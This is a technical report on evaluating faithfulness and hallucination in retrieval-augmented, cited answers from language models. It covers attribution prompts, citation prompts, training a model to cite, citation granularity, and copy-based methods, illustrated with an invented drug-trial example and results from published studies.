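# Evaluating Faithfulness and Hallucination in Attributed Text Generation

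## What is grounded question answering, and what counts as a hallucination?

In grounded question answering, a language model receives a question together with documents, which make up its context, and answers from those documents. The model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For example, a customer might ask whether a subscription plan includes email support, and the model would answer from the company's policy pages. A clinician might ask about a drug and get an answer drawn from trial reports. When the answer also cites documents as the sources of its statements, researchers call this attributed text generation.

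A model without documents answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date, and readers can't look it up. Giving the model documents helps with both problems, but models still add details, change numbers and draw conclusions that the documents don't support. Such statements are usually called hallucinations. Both "hallucination" and its usual opposite, "faithfulness", have several meanings.

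### How a system produces a grounded answer

Sometimes the user pastes the documents in. More often a system searches for them and hands them to the model, an arrangement that goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned every passage into a vector (a long list of numbers), turned the question into another, and picked the five or ten passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's, a rough measure of how well the two match. A generator then wrote the answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was

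$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where *z* runs over the chosen passages, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token of the answer, and η and θ are the parameters of the retriever and the generator, the numbers that training adjusts. Each passage counts in proportion to the weight that the retriever gives it. Most later systems drop the weighted sum and put all the passages into one prompt, with an instruction to use nothing else.

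The instruction is necessary because θ appears in every factor of that product. At each token, the generator can draw on the passage or on parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any document. Lewis and colleagues observed both. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Both sources could also contribute to a single phrase. In a text about Hemingway, a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had most of the weight when the model produced the word "Sun", but no passage stood out after that, because the model could complete the title from parametric knowledge. A reader couldn't tell from the finished sentence which source had supplied which words.

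### An example with three answers

The following example is invented. There is no such drug and no such trial.

> Passage [1]: The trial enrolled 412 adults. Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks.
>
> Passage [2]: Rash occurred in 3% of adults taking Drug A.
>
> Question: Does Drug A work, and is it safe?

(Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading, and mmHg is the unit.)

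Developers have three main ways of keeping the answer close to the passages. With an attribution prompt, they tell the model to answer strictly from the context. With a citation prompt, they number the passages and tell the model to mark which one supports each statement. A copy-based method, which may be a prompt, a rule for choosing tokens or extra training, makes the answer reuse the exact words of the context. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared all three. For the drug passages, the answers might look like this:

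| Approach | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Attribution prompt | In a trial of 412 adults, Drug A reduced systolic blood pressure by 9 mmHg after 12 weeks. On safety, the documents mention only a rash, in 3% of adults taking the drug. |
| Citation prompt | Drug A reduced systolic blood pressure by 9 mmHg after 12 weeks [1]. A rash occurred in 3% of adults taking it [2]. |
| Copy-based method | Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks. Rash occurred in 3% of adults taking Drug A. |

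These answers are all acceptable but a little unsatisfying, because the reader wanted a yes or no on safety and the passages report only one side effect and its frequency. The passages also don't mention a comparison group, so even "it works" would be a generous reading of passage [1]. Gaps like these make unsupported statements more likely. For example, "Drug A is safe" would give the reader a direct answer, but nothing in the context supports it.

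### Four properties of a cited statement

Suppose the model writes that Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg and cites passage [1]. A careful reader might have four questions about that statement.

Is it true? Factual truth depends on what happened in the trial, whatever any document has to offer on the subject.

An answer has contextual faithfulness when it contains only what the context supports, whether or not the context is true. Support here means entailment, so anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the statement they support.

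Citation correctness is whether the cited passage supports the statement. This is also a test of entailment, but the statement has to follow from the particular passage it cites.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from parametric knowledge, then find a matching passage and cite it. They call this post-rationalization, and the output can be identical to that of a model that used the passage.

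The drug example shows that one of these properties can hold without another. We assume that the trial really found a drop of 9 mmHg, except in the first row, and that Drug A is a once-daily tablet.

| Statement and how it came about | Factually true | Contextually faithful | Citation correct | Citation faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg [1]", taken from passage [1], which contains a misprint: the trial found 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
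| "Drug A is a once-daily tablet [2]", from parametric knowledge | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg [2]", taken from passage [1] but with the wrong number attached | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg [1]", from parametric knowledge; the model would have written 9 whatever figure passage [1] gave | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For a single statement, the last three columns are nested. A faithful citation must be correct, and a correct citation means that at least one passage in the context supports the statement. Truth is separate from these three properties, so the misprint passes every check except a comparison with real-world facts.

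Comparing the statement with the passage can't detect the case in the bottom row, because the two agree. Detecting it takes an experiment, such as changing the 9 in the passage and asking the question again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a similar test in *Cited but Unused* and found that, in all but the smallest models, statements from parametric knowledge carried citations about as often as statements from the passages.

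It matters whether the model's 9 came from passage [1], even though a reader who finds the 9 there has the evidence either way. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law and medicine are so complex that checking support is itself hard, so people rely on the citation as a report of where the statement came from. A simpler reason is that if someone corrects the passage to 6, a model whose answer never depended on it will keep writing 9.

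Papers use "faithfulness" both for whether a source supports a claim and for whether the model used that source to produce it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) applies the phrase "faithfulness gap" to citations that don't support their claims, while *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses "faithful" only for citations whose document causally influenced the statement. Other terms overlap too. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers and found that 75% aim to "cite", 62% to "attribute" and 13% to "quote", with many using more than one term. In this report, contextual faithfulness means support from the context, and citation faithfulness means that the cited passage both supports the statement and was causally used to produce it.

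### Hallucination relative to what?

The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers also judged text against its source, and counted unsupported text as hallucination even when it was true. When models began answering questions without a source document, the term came to include factual errors. Some of the evidence in the original RAG paper concerns this later sense. Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of generated quiz clues. The evaluators found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version without retrieval more factual in 7.1%, where "factual" meant that trusted outside sources could corroborate the text.

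Researchers in the two traditions can reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the context places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that answer a hallucination, while someone who studies question answering without documents might call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that any definition has to specify a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In grounded question answering, as most work on RAG treats it, the supplied passages are the reference world, the model sees all of them, and they override parametric knowledge.

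A true statement can therefore be a hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 but the model writes 1998, which is correct. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired people to mark the hallucinations in nearly 18,000 model answers. They included true information that the context doesn't mention, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, reasoning that models often get such details wrong and may have outdated knowledge. They also gave this information a separate tag, so that anyone who disagrees can leave it out.

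In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that the strict rule is practical because an auditor can check every claim using only the documents. They concede that when the context is incomplete or wrong, a checker that follows the rule will flag true statements and pass false ones. That limitation seems acceptable for a drug question, provided nobody mistakes a clean score for a guarantee of truth. So from here on, "hallucination" means a statement in an answer that the context does not support, and "factual error" means a false statement about the world.

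### Fabrication, distortion and false association

Long and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hallucination, and the drug passages can illustrate each.

A fabrication has no anchor in the context. "Drug A also lowers cholesterol" would be one, since cholesterol appears in neither passage.

A distortion changes something in the context, such as a number, date, subject, or conclusion. "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 12 mmHg at 9 weeks" swaps two figures, an error that a hurried reader would miss. Some papers label distortions "Twist". Real cases can be just as small. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the passage recommends weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy for the best ultrasound pictures, but the answer gives weeks 20 to 32, the passage's range for good pictures. In a case from Yu and colleagues, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote 100 passengers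 and 5 crew.

A false association joins separate facts into a conclusion that they don't support. An example is "About 12 of the 412 adults in the trial developed a rash." 3% of 412 is a little over 12, but passage [2] doesn't link its 3% to this trial, and passage [1] doesn't establish that all 412 adults took the drug. Some papers label this error "Causal", which is slightly misleading because the faulty link needn't be one of cause and effect, as it is in the cruder example "The drop in blood pressure caused the rash."

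An answer may combine facts if together they entail it. Yu and colleagues describe a company policy spread over several sentences: only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension, only new users with verified identity are eligible, and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. An answer that promises verified new users a single seven-day extension of the free trial depends on all of those sentences and is contextually faithful.

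These kinds of hallucination can overlap. "Drug A is safe" could be classed as a fabrication or as an exaggeration of passage [2]. Such statements are also easy to miss. Yu and colleagues re-examined part of the RAGTruth collection and marked 3,540 stretches of text that the original annotators had not. Unsupported generalizations made up 39% of them, errors in numbers or logic 25%, and tentative inferences restated as fact 18%. In the original annotation, two people marked each answer independently. They agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, but on the exact stretch of text only 78.8% of the time.

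Many papers use a coarser division, between text that conflicts with the context and baseless text, which the context neither supports nor contradicts. Most distortions are conflicts, while most fabrications and false associations are baseless. (The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" draw roughly the same line, though *HalluLens* (2025) redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data.) Baseless text dominates in question answering. It accounts for about 29,000 of some 31,300 hallucinated characters in the question-answering portion of RAGTruth, according to *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026). Those answers came from 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the proportions may have changed since. They still matter for interpreting the results of Long and colleagues, who define fabrication but whose LLM judge, a language model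 that compares other models' answers, rates those answers only for distortion and false association.

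## What do attribution and citation prompts ask a model to do?

Long and colleagues print their two very short baseline prompts in full. In the attribution prompt, they tell the model that its answer should be "strictly based on the following context", then supply the context and the question. In the citation prompt, they repeat that sentence with "numbered passages" in place of "context" and ask for numbers in square brackets "at the end of sentences that are supported by the evidence".

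Attribution and citation prompts differ by about one sentence, but they come from two lines of research. Researchers developed attribution prompts to stop models from answering from parametric knowledge, and citation prompts to let readers check the answers.

### Attribution prompts

Long and colleagues credit their attribution prompt to *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tried several ways of making a model follow a passage that contradicts its parametric knowledge. The simplest was to add "based on the given text" to the question. Another was to add a separate instruction, which a language model drafted. A third was to present the passage as somebody's opinion. For the drug example, the prompt would say that Bob said, "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks", and then ask whether Drug A works in Bob's opinion.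 Zhou and colleagues reason that people can answer a factual question from memory, but have to read what Bob said to report his view.

They tested the prompts on Natural Questions items that the model already answered correctly without a passage. In each supporting passage, they replaced the answer with a random name of the same type to create a counterfactual context. In one passage, Bosco replaced Lady Gaga as the headliner of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 still answered "Lady Gaga", even when the prompt included "based on the given text". It answered "Bosco" when the prompt presented the passage as Bob's opinion.

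Their main score is the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers that contain the original name and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share that contain the substitute. With the plain prompt these were 32.1% and 59.0%, so the ratio was 32.1 / 91.1, or 35.2%. A model that always followed the passage would score 0.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the worked examples that they placed before the question. These are the memorization ratios for text-davinci-003:

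| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Written instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion plus instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Ordinary examples made the model less faithful, perhaps because it could answer those from memory too. Counterfactual examples helped more than any rewording. But they came from the training portion of the same altered collection as the test questions, so the model may partly have learned that answers in this collection tend to be strange. The new prompts did little harm when the passage was accurate. Without worked examples, the correct name appeared in 92.1% of answers to the plain prompt and 90.5% of answers to the combined one.

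The prompts also made models more likely to answer "I don't know". On multiple-choice questions whose retrieved documents didn't contain the answer, text-davinci-003 chose that option 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the combined one, and it still got every answerable question right. The combined prompt seemed to make the much smaller Llama-2-7B choose "I don't know" more often whether or not the documents contained the answer. With worked examples, the prompt raised that model's score on unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered its score on answerable ones from 56.5% to 43.5%.

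The baseline that Long and colleagues use is much closer to "based on the given text" than to "in Bob's opinion", so a method that outperforms it has outperformed a fairly weak version of the idea. Zhou and colleagues assume throughout that the context is reliable.

### "According to" prompting

"According to" prompting adds an instruction to the prompt without supplying any documents. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) used sentences such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". They hoped the model would quote Wikipedia text it had memorized during training, on the premise that quoted text is not invented.

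To measure quoting, they defined the QUIP-Score (for "Quoted Information Precision"):

$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y; C) = \frac{\sum_{g \in Y} \mathbb{1}_C(g)}{|g \in Y|}$$

Here *Y* is the answer, *C* is a trusted collection of text, and *g* runs over every 25-character stretch (about five words) of the answer. The indicator is 1 if the stretch appears verbatim in the collection and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of stretches that the collection contains.

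Suppose the collection held only passage [1], and the model wrote "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg at 12 weeks." That sentence has 55 characters, so it contains 31 overlapping stretches of 25 characters. Twelve end before the wrong digit and match the passage, while the other 19 include it and don't match, so the QUIP-Score is 12/31, or about 0.39. The accurate paraphrase "Systolic pressure fell 9 mmHg by week 12 on Drug A" scores 0 because it shares no 25-character stretch with the passage. Weller and colleagues accept this limitation and call the score a lower bound on grounding.

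Quoting did go along with accuracy in their data. They sampled 50 answers from each of four score bands and found hallucinations in 20% of the answers below 0.25 and 6% of those above 0.75. (They judged the answers against reference answers and Google results, so these are closer to factual errors than to hallucinations in the sense used here.)

Prompt wording had a modest effect on ChatGPT. On Natural Questions, the best wording raised the average QUIP-Score from 32.8% to 37.0% and the share of exactly correct answers from 32.9% to 33.9%. Telling the model to use Reddit instead lowered the QUIP-Score to 26.5%, so it was responding to the meaning of the instruction. Across the models and question sets tested, the relative gain in QUIP-Score ranged from 5% to 105%. But pressing harder for quotation could backfire. A prompt that announced "a direct quote" from Wikipedia left the score at 33.8%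 and cut correct answers to 27.6%. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) goes beyond prompting by training models to quote from their training data, and it also uses QUIP-Score to measure quotation.

Both kinds of prompt leave the reader to find the text that supports the answer. When the prompt asks for Bob's opinion, the model answers "Bosco" and the reader has to search the context for it. If the prompt says "According to Wikipedia", the reader has to search all of Wikipedia, and Weller and colleagues don't try to identify the article.

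### The citation prompt

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for answers with citations, and tried various prompting strategies on it. ALCE has three sets of questions: ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several short answers, ELI5 has requests for simple explanations, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list.

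Gao and colleagues number the search results in their prompt and tell the model to write an accurate, engaging and concise answer using only those results, in an unbiased, journalistic tone. They warn it that some results may be irrelevant. The model must support every factual claim with a citation and cite one to three documents per sentence. If several documents support a sentence, it should cite the smallest set that suffices.

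Citations are meant to make checking easier, since a reader who sees "[2]" after the claim about rashes knows which passage to open. But the prompt doesn't guarantee that the text agrees with the source. The model generates "[2]" the same way it generates any other token, and nothing compares the sentence with passage [2] before the reader sees it. Long and colleagues make this criticism of citation methods in general.

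Requiring at least one citation per sentence might even lead to false citations. If the model has written "Drug A is safe", it can obey the rule only by adding a citation to a claim that neither passage supports. The shorter prompt from Long and colleagues is better on this point, at least in principle. It requests citations only for supported sentences, so a missing citation could warn readers that a sentence is unsupported.

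Small models often ignored citation instructions. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) tested the ALCE prompt on two 7-billion-parameter models. On ELI5, Llama 2 left 62.4% of its sentences uncited and Zephyr left 54.5%. Nearly every answer had at least one uncited sentence, and some cited documents that didn't exist. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would break the format.

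### What the request for citations changes

Qi and colleagues also compared the ALCE prompt with a copy that left out the citation rules. Everything else stayed the same, including the instruction to use only the search results.

| Model and prompt | Citation F1 | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, with citation rules | 45.6 | 9.9 | 28.6 |
| Zephyr, without | 34.1 | 11.3 | 34.3 |
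| Llama 2, with citation rules | 27.6 | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 2, without | 20.6 | 13.0 | 26.4 |

Citation F1 measures whether the cited documents support the sentence and whether each one is needed. Asking for citations raised citation F1 for both models but lowered correctness and fluency.

For this table, Qi and colleagues replaced any citations the models wrote with ones from their own method, which examines the model's internal computations. They had to, because the second prompt yields no citations to score. The table therefore shows that a model told to cite writes text that is easier to match to a document, not that the model cites well. The models' own citations scored 30.6 for Zephyr and 26.0 for Llama 2.

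The loss of correctness is also a little hard to interpret. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) explains that, on ELI5, ALCE measures correctness as the share of claims in a reference answer that the model's answer entails. The reference answer doesn't come from the search results, so a model that sticks more closely to those results could lose points for omitting something true, even though the prompt arguably required the omission. Qi and colleagues don't separate this effect from a real decline in quality, and the differences of 1.2 to 1.4 points come from two small models on one dataset.

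### Citing while writing or afterwards

A developer could add citations after the text is written, so that citing doesn't interfere with the writing. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compares citing during writing with citing afterward on four datasets: ALCE; LongBench-Cite, which has much longer documents; REASONS, about citations in scientific papers; and FEVER, a collection of single factual claims to verify. It tests four methods of each type, nearly all with Llama-3.1-8B.

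Two expert annotators rated 100 outputs for each method and dataset. On average, "answer correctness" was 69% for citing while writing and 78% for citing afterwards. "Citation hallucination" was 41% and 37%, respectively.

The names of both measures are misleading. An answer counted as correct only if its cited evidence supported every claim in it, so this is a strict test of citation correctness and does not directly measure truth. An answer had a citation hallucination if its citations were invented or pointed outside the reference collection. The averages combine methods with and without retrieval, which probably explains why so many citations were bad in both groups.

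For high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing the answer, but their automatic scores only partly support this advice. They tested three kinds of method (a bare prompt, retrieval, and a more elaborate pipeline) on all four datasets, both citing while writing and citing afterwards, which gives twelve matched comparisons. Citing afterwards included more of the expected sources in ten of them, but citing while writing had the higher automatic score for citation correctness in eight.

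The reversal is sharpest on FEVER, where the elaborate method that cites while writing scored 94% for citation correctness, against 77% for its counterpart that cites afterwards. But it cited less often, with coverage of 27% against 74%. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures.

On ALCE, the prompt for citing afterwards scored 0.881 for citation correctness without retrieval but 0.340 with it, which conflicts with the paper's main finding that retrieval improves citations everywhere. The version without retrieval also has the model answer and insert citations in a single response, so it hardly separates the two steps. The coverage advantage seems reasonably secure, but whether later citations are more accurate seems to depend on the dataset.

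Citing afterwards also invites post-rationalization, since the second pass looks for support for a draft that already exists.

### Training a model to cite

Gao and colleagues left training for later work because few cited answers existed to train on. Others have since used synthetic data for training. For example, the system Front, from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), learns to prefer cited answers written by a GPT model over those written by a weaker model.

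Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, argue that better data won't suffice, because a model treats "[2]" as a generic placeholder with no link to the second document. They give the marker a meaning. In an ordinary model, every token has an embedding, a vector that represents it. In C2-Cite, each citation marker becomes a single token whose embedding is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in its document:

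$$\mathbf{c}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{e}_j^{(i)}$$

where **e**<sub>j</sub><sup>(i)</sup> is the embedding of the *j*-th of *N* tokens in document *i*.

As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether each token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the model converts its internal state into a vector, compares that vector with every **c**<sub>i</sub>, and gives the highest probability to the document that matches best. During training, an additional loss term encourages the model to attend to a citation when generating the words that follow it.

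The results below are averages over the three ALCE datasets, all with Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE prompt, no training | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Front | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary training on SynSciQA++ | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| C2-Cite, trained on SynSciQA++ | 53.2 | 24.3 |

The paper reports relative gains of 5.8% and 17.4% over Front, based on the differences in the table. Comparing the last two rows is probably more informative, since both models were trained on the same synthetic cited answers. There, C2-Cite improves citations a great deal and correctness somewhat. On QAMPARI's list questions, however, the untrained model scored higher than C2-Cite for correctness, 18.6 against 13.8.

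Front improves citations while lowering correctness, much as the prompt did for Qi and colleagues. Yu, Bai and colleagues also found that a model gave less correct answers when they trained it on SynSciQA++ answers with the citations than when they trained it on the same answers without them. They suggest that the citation markers may disrupt patterns the model learned in its original training, but they don't test this separately.

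It's also unclear how much an averaged embedding can improve the accuracy of a single detail. Changing the 9 in passage [1] to a 6 would hardly move the average over all of its tokens. The mechanism should help a model choose the passage about blood pressure over the one about rashes, but it has no obvious way to stop the model from writing the wrong number and then citing the right passage.

### How much text should a citation cover?

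A citation can point to a document, a paragraph or a sentence. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of papers use document-level citations, 40% paragraph-level and 12% sentence-level, but sentence-level citation is growing faster. People usually argue for it because a reader can check one sentence quickly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested how the size of the chunks a model can cite affects its citations. They gave four models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, complete documents cut into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. A model that cites larger chunks will cite more text, so they compared only statements whose citations covered similar numbers of sentences.

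Citation F1 was lowest for chunks of one or two sentences and usually highest for chunks of four to eight. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences for a statement, its score was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with chunks of eight. Moving from single sentences to the best chunk size barely changed the correctness of the answers (−2.3% to +4.4%, depending on the model).

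They explain that a single sentence often can't support a claim by itself. In the drug example, the claim "In a trial of 412 adults, Drug A lowered systolic pressure" needs both sentences of passage [1], and a model that cites only the second leaves out the evidence that the trial had 412 adults.

However, part of the improvement could come from the scoring, which counts a chunk as relevant if anything in it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, three of which are relevant and together support the claim. Cited separately, the eight sentences get a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of about 0.55, but cited as one chunk they get 1 on both.

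Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that recall, which judges all the cited text together and so doesn't depend on where the text is cut, gets worse at the largest chunk size in 14 of 16 cases. This is good evidence against very large chunks, but weaker evidence that the gain from one sentence to eight is real, because much of that gain is in precision, the part of the score that the lenient rule inflates. Some of the gain may well be real, since recall also peaked at eight sentences in the two cases they examine most closely, but how much is uncertain.

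The best chunk size also varied by task. For Llama-3.3-70B citing 16 to 31 sentences, the best size was 16 sentences on government reports, where the evidence is in long continuous blocks, and 4 on questions that require combining facts from separate places. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose one size per dataset. On the other half, citation F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences.

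They didn't measure how long people take to check a citation, although saving that time was the original reason for making citations short. They report that models restricted to citing single sentences cited about nine for a typical statement in the 8-to-15 range, and that only 30% to 39% of those sentences were relevant. Readers might prefer one paragraph to nine scattered sentences, but it would take an experiment with readers to establish that.

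## How do copy-based methods work?

With an attribution prompt or a citation prompt, the model still puts the passages into its own words, and it may change a number or drop a condition when it does. Copy-based methods reduce this rewording. For example, if the model copies the phrase "lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg" whole from passage [1], it can't change the 9 to a 6 by paraphrasing.

According to Long and colleagues, a second advantage is that copied text serves as its own evidence. A reader who doubts a copied phrase can search the context for it without needing a citation. This works better for long phrases, since a search for "adults" finds both drug passages and doesn't show which one the word was copied from.

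Both advantages apply only within each copied fragment. A model can copy two fragments exactly and still join them into a false statement. Researchers ran into this problem early.

### From copied words to verified quotes

Researchers used copying to reduce factual errors before today's chatbots existed. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), a paper on summarizing news articles, noted that the neural networks of the time tended to reproduce factual details inaccurately. It introduced a pointer-generator network, which could either generate a word from its vocabulary or point to a word in the article and copy it.

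Two years later, Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, examined summaries from these networks. The networks had learned to copy most of the time, yet their summaries still contained grammatical sentences with factual errors. The researchers traced the errors to the network's attention jumping wrongly from one part of the article to another. Because the network copies word by word, it can start a sentence with words from one paragraph and finish it with words from another.

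*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that kept copied text separate from the rest of its answer. GopherCite was a version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. It used Google search results to answer questions in a fixed layout: a claim in the model's own words, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document. For the drug question, it might state that Drug A lowers blood pressure and then quote the second sentence of passage [1].

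After a short round of training on about 5,000 answers that human raters had approved, the model quoted perfectly around 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining errors, Menick and colleagues changed how the system chose tokens. The program ruled out every token that would break a quotation's match with the documents, but allowed any token in the claim.

An exact quotation may still be poor evidence for an answer. Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by their quotations for 80% of questions in a subset of Natural Questions and 67% in a subset of ELI5. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

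The model also generates the claim before the quotation, so it can select the quotation to justify an answer it has already given, which is known as post-rationalization. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they make no attempt to guarantee that the quotation reflects the reason for the claim.

### Coverage and density

To study copying, researchers need to measure it. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised two measures for comparing news summaries with their articles, and Long and colleagues apply them to answers and their context:

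$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f| \qquad\qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|^2$$

Here |*A*| is the number of tokens in the answer, *F* is the set of copied fragments, and |*f*| is the length of a fragment. Copy coverage, κ, is the share of the answer's tokens that lie in copied fragments. Copy density, δ, is the average length of the fragment that each token belongs to, with tokens outside any fragment counting as zero. Density squares the fragment lengths, which gives long fragments more weight.

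A greedy algorithm identifies the fragments. It starts at the first token of the answer, finds every place that token occurs in the context, and extends each match until the two texts differ. It records the longest match as a fragment and continues from the token after it. If a token doesn't occur in the context, the algorithm moves to the next token.

The answer "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks, but rash was common" has 15 tokens if each word or number counts as one and punctuation and capital letters are ignored. The match starting at "Drug" runs for 11 tokens in passage [1] but only 2 in passage [2], so the algorithm keeps the longer one. "Rash" matches the first word of passage [2], but the next word there is "occurred" rather than "was", so this fragment has length 1. "But", "was" and "common" have no match. Coverage is (11 + 1) / 15 = 0.80, and density is (121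 + 1) / 15 = 8.13.

The answer is mostly copied and still contains a distortion, because the passage gives a rate of 3% and the model has turned it into "common". (European drug labels do use "common" for rates from 1% to 10%, but a patient would probably expect more than 3 in 100.) Two other sentences show how far copying and support can come apart:

| Answer | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density | Supported? |
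|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure fell 9 mmHg by week 12 on Drug A | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.73 | 1.27 | Yes |
| Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks, but rash was common | 11, 1 | 0.80 | 8.13 | No |
| Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks in 3% of adults taking Drug A | 11, 7 | 1.00 | 9.44 | No |

The last sentence consists entirely of copied text, but it attaches the 3% from the rash passage to the fall in blood pressure. When Grusky and colleagues introduced density, they similarly warned that a summary could have high coverage and still rearrange the article's words to convey ideas that the article doesn't contain. Density penalizes rearrangement of single words, but one bad join between two long fragments barely lowers it.

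Density also depends on length. An answer copied in one piece has a density equal to its number of tokens, so a long copied answer scores higher than a short one. Coverage gives credit for trivial matches, since a word like "of" counts as copied if it occurs anywhere in the context.

Long and colleagues did have some reason to use these measures as a stand-in for faithfulness. When they compared six models' answers to the 839 questions in the question-answering portion of RAGTruth, the models that copied more also hallucinated less. But six models is a small sample, and a better model might copy more and hallucinate less for unrelated reasons.

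### Copying by prompt

Long and colleagues developed three prompting methods, which differ in how much the model may write for itself.

CP-Order is the strictest. The model first lists, word for word, every complete sentence in the context that could help answer the question. A program checks each sentence against the context. The model then receives the selected sentences with ID numbers and returns only the IDs, in the order the sentences should appear in the answer. For the drug question, the answer might be the sentence on blood pressure followed by the sentence on rash, as in the first example. The model cannot add "Drug A is safe" because it returns only IDs in the second step.

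However, the program's check is a little loose because it accepts sentences that are at least 95% similar to the source. Changing the 9 in passage [1] to a 6 alters one of its 55 characters, so the altered sentence would be 98% similar by an ordinary character-based measure and would pass. The error would remain unless the program then pastes in the original sentence.

Reordering can also change what a sentence means. Suppose passage [1] continued, "The effect had disappeared by week 24." If the model put that sentence after the one about rash, a reader would conclude that the rash had disappeared, even though every sentence in the answer was an exact copy.

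CP-Link begins with the same extraction step. To make the answer read less like a list, the model then writes transitions of no more than 15 words between neighboring sentences, and may add an introduction and a conclusion. Long and colleagues don't intend the transitions to introduce new facts, but their prompt for this step doesn't prohibit it. A transition within the word limit could still add a new claim, such as "Drug A is therefore both safe and effective."

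CP-Refine drops the extraction step and uses a loop with two roles, both played by a language model. A writer drafts an answer, under instructions to reuse relevant text, preserve its exact wording, add as little as possible and keep the English natural. A reviewer then makes up to three suggestions about copying, faithfulness to the context and relevance to the question, and the writer revises the draft. The loop ends after five rounds or when the draft's copying score reaches 0.99. With the settings that Long and colleagues used, the score is

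$$\sigma = 0.6\,\kappa + \min\!\left(\frac{\delta^{0.25}}{4},\; 0.4\right)$$

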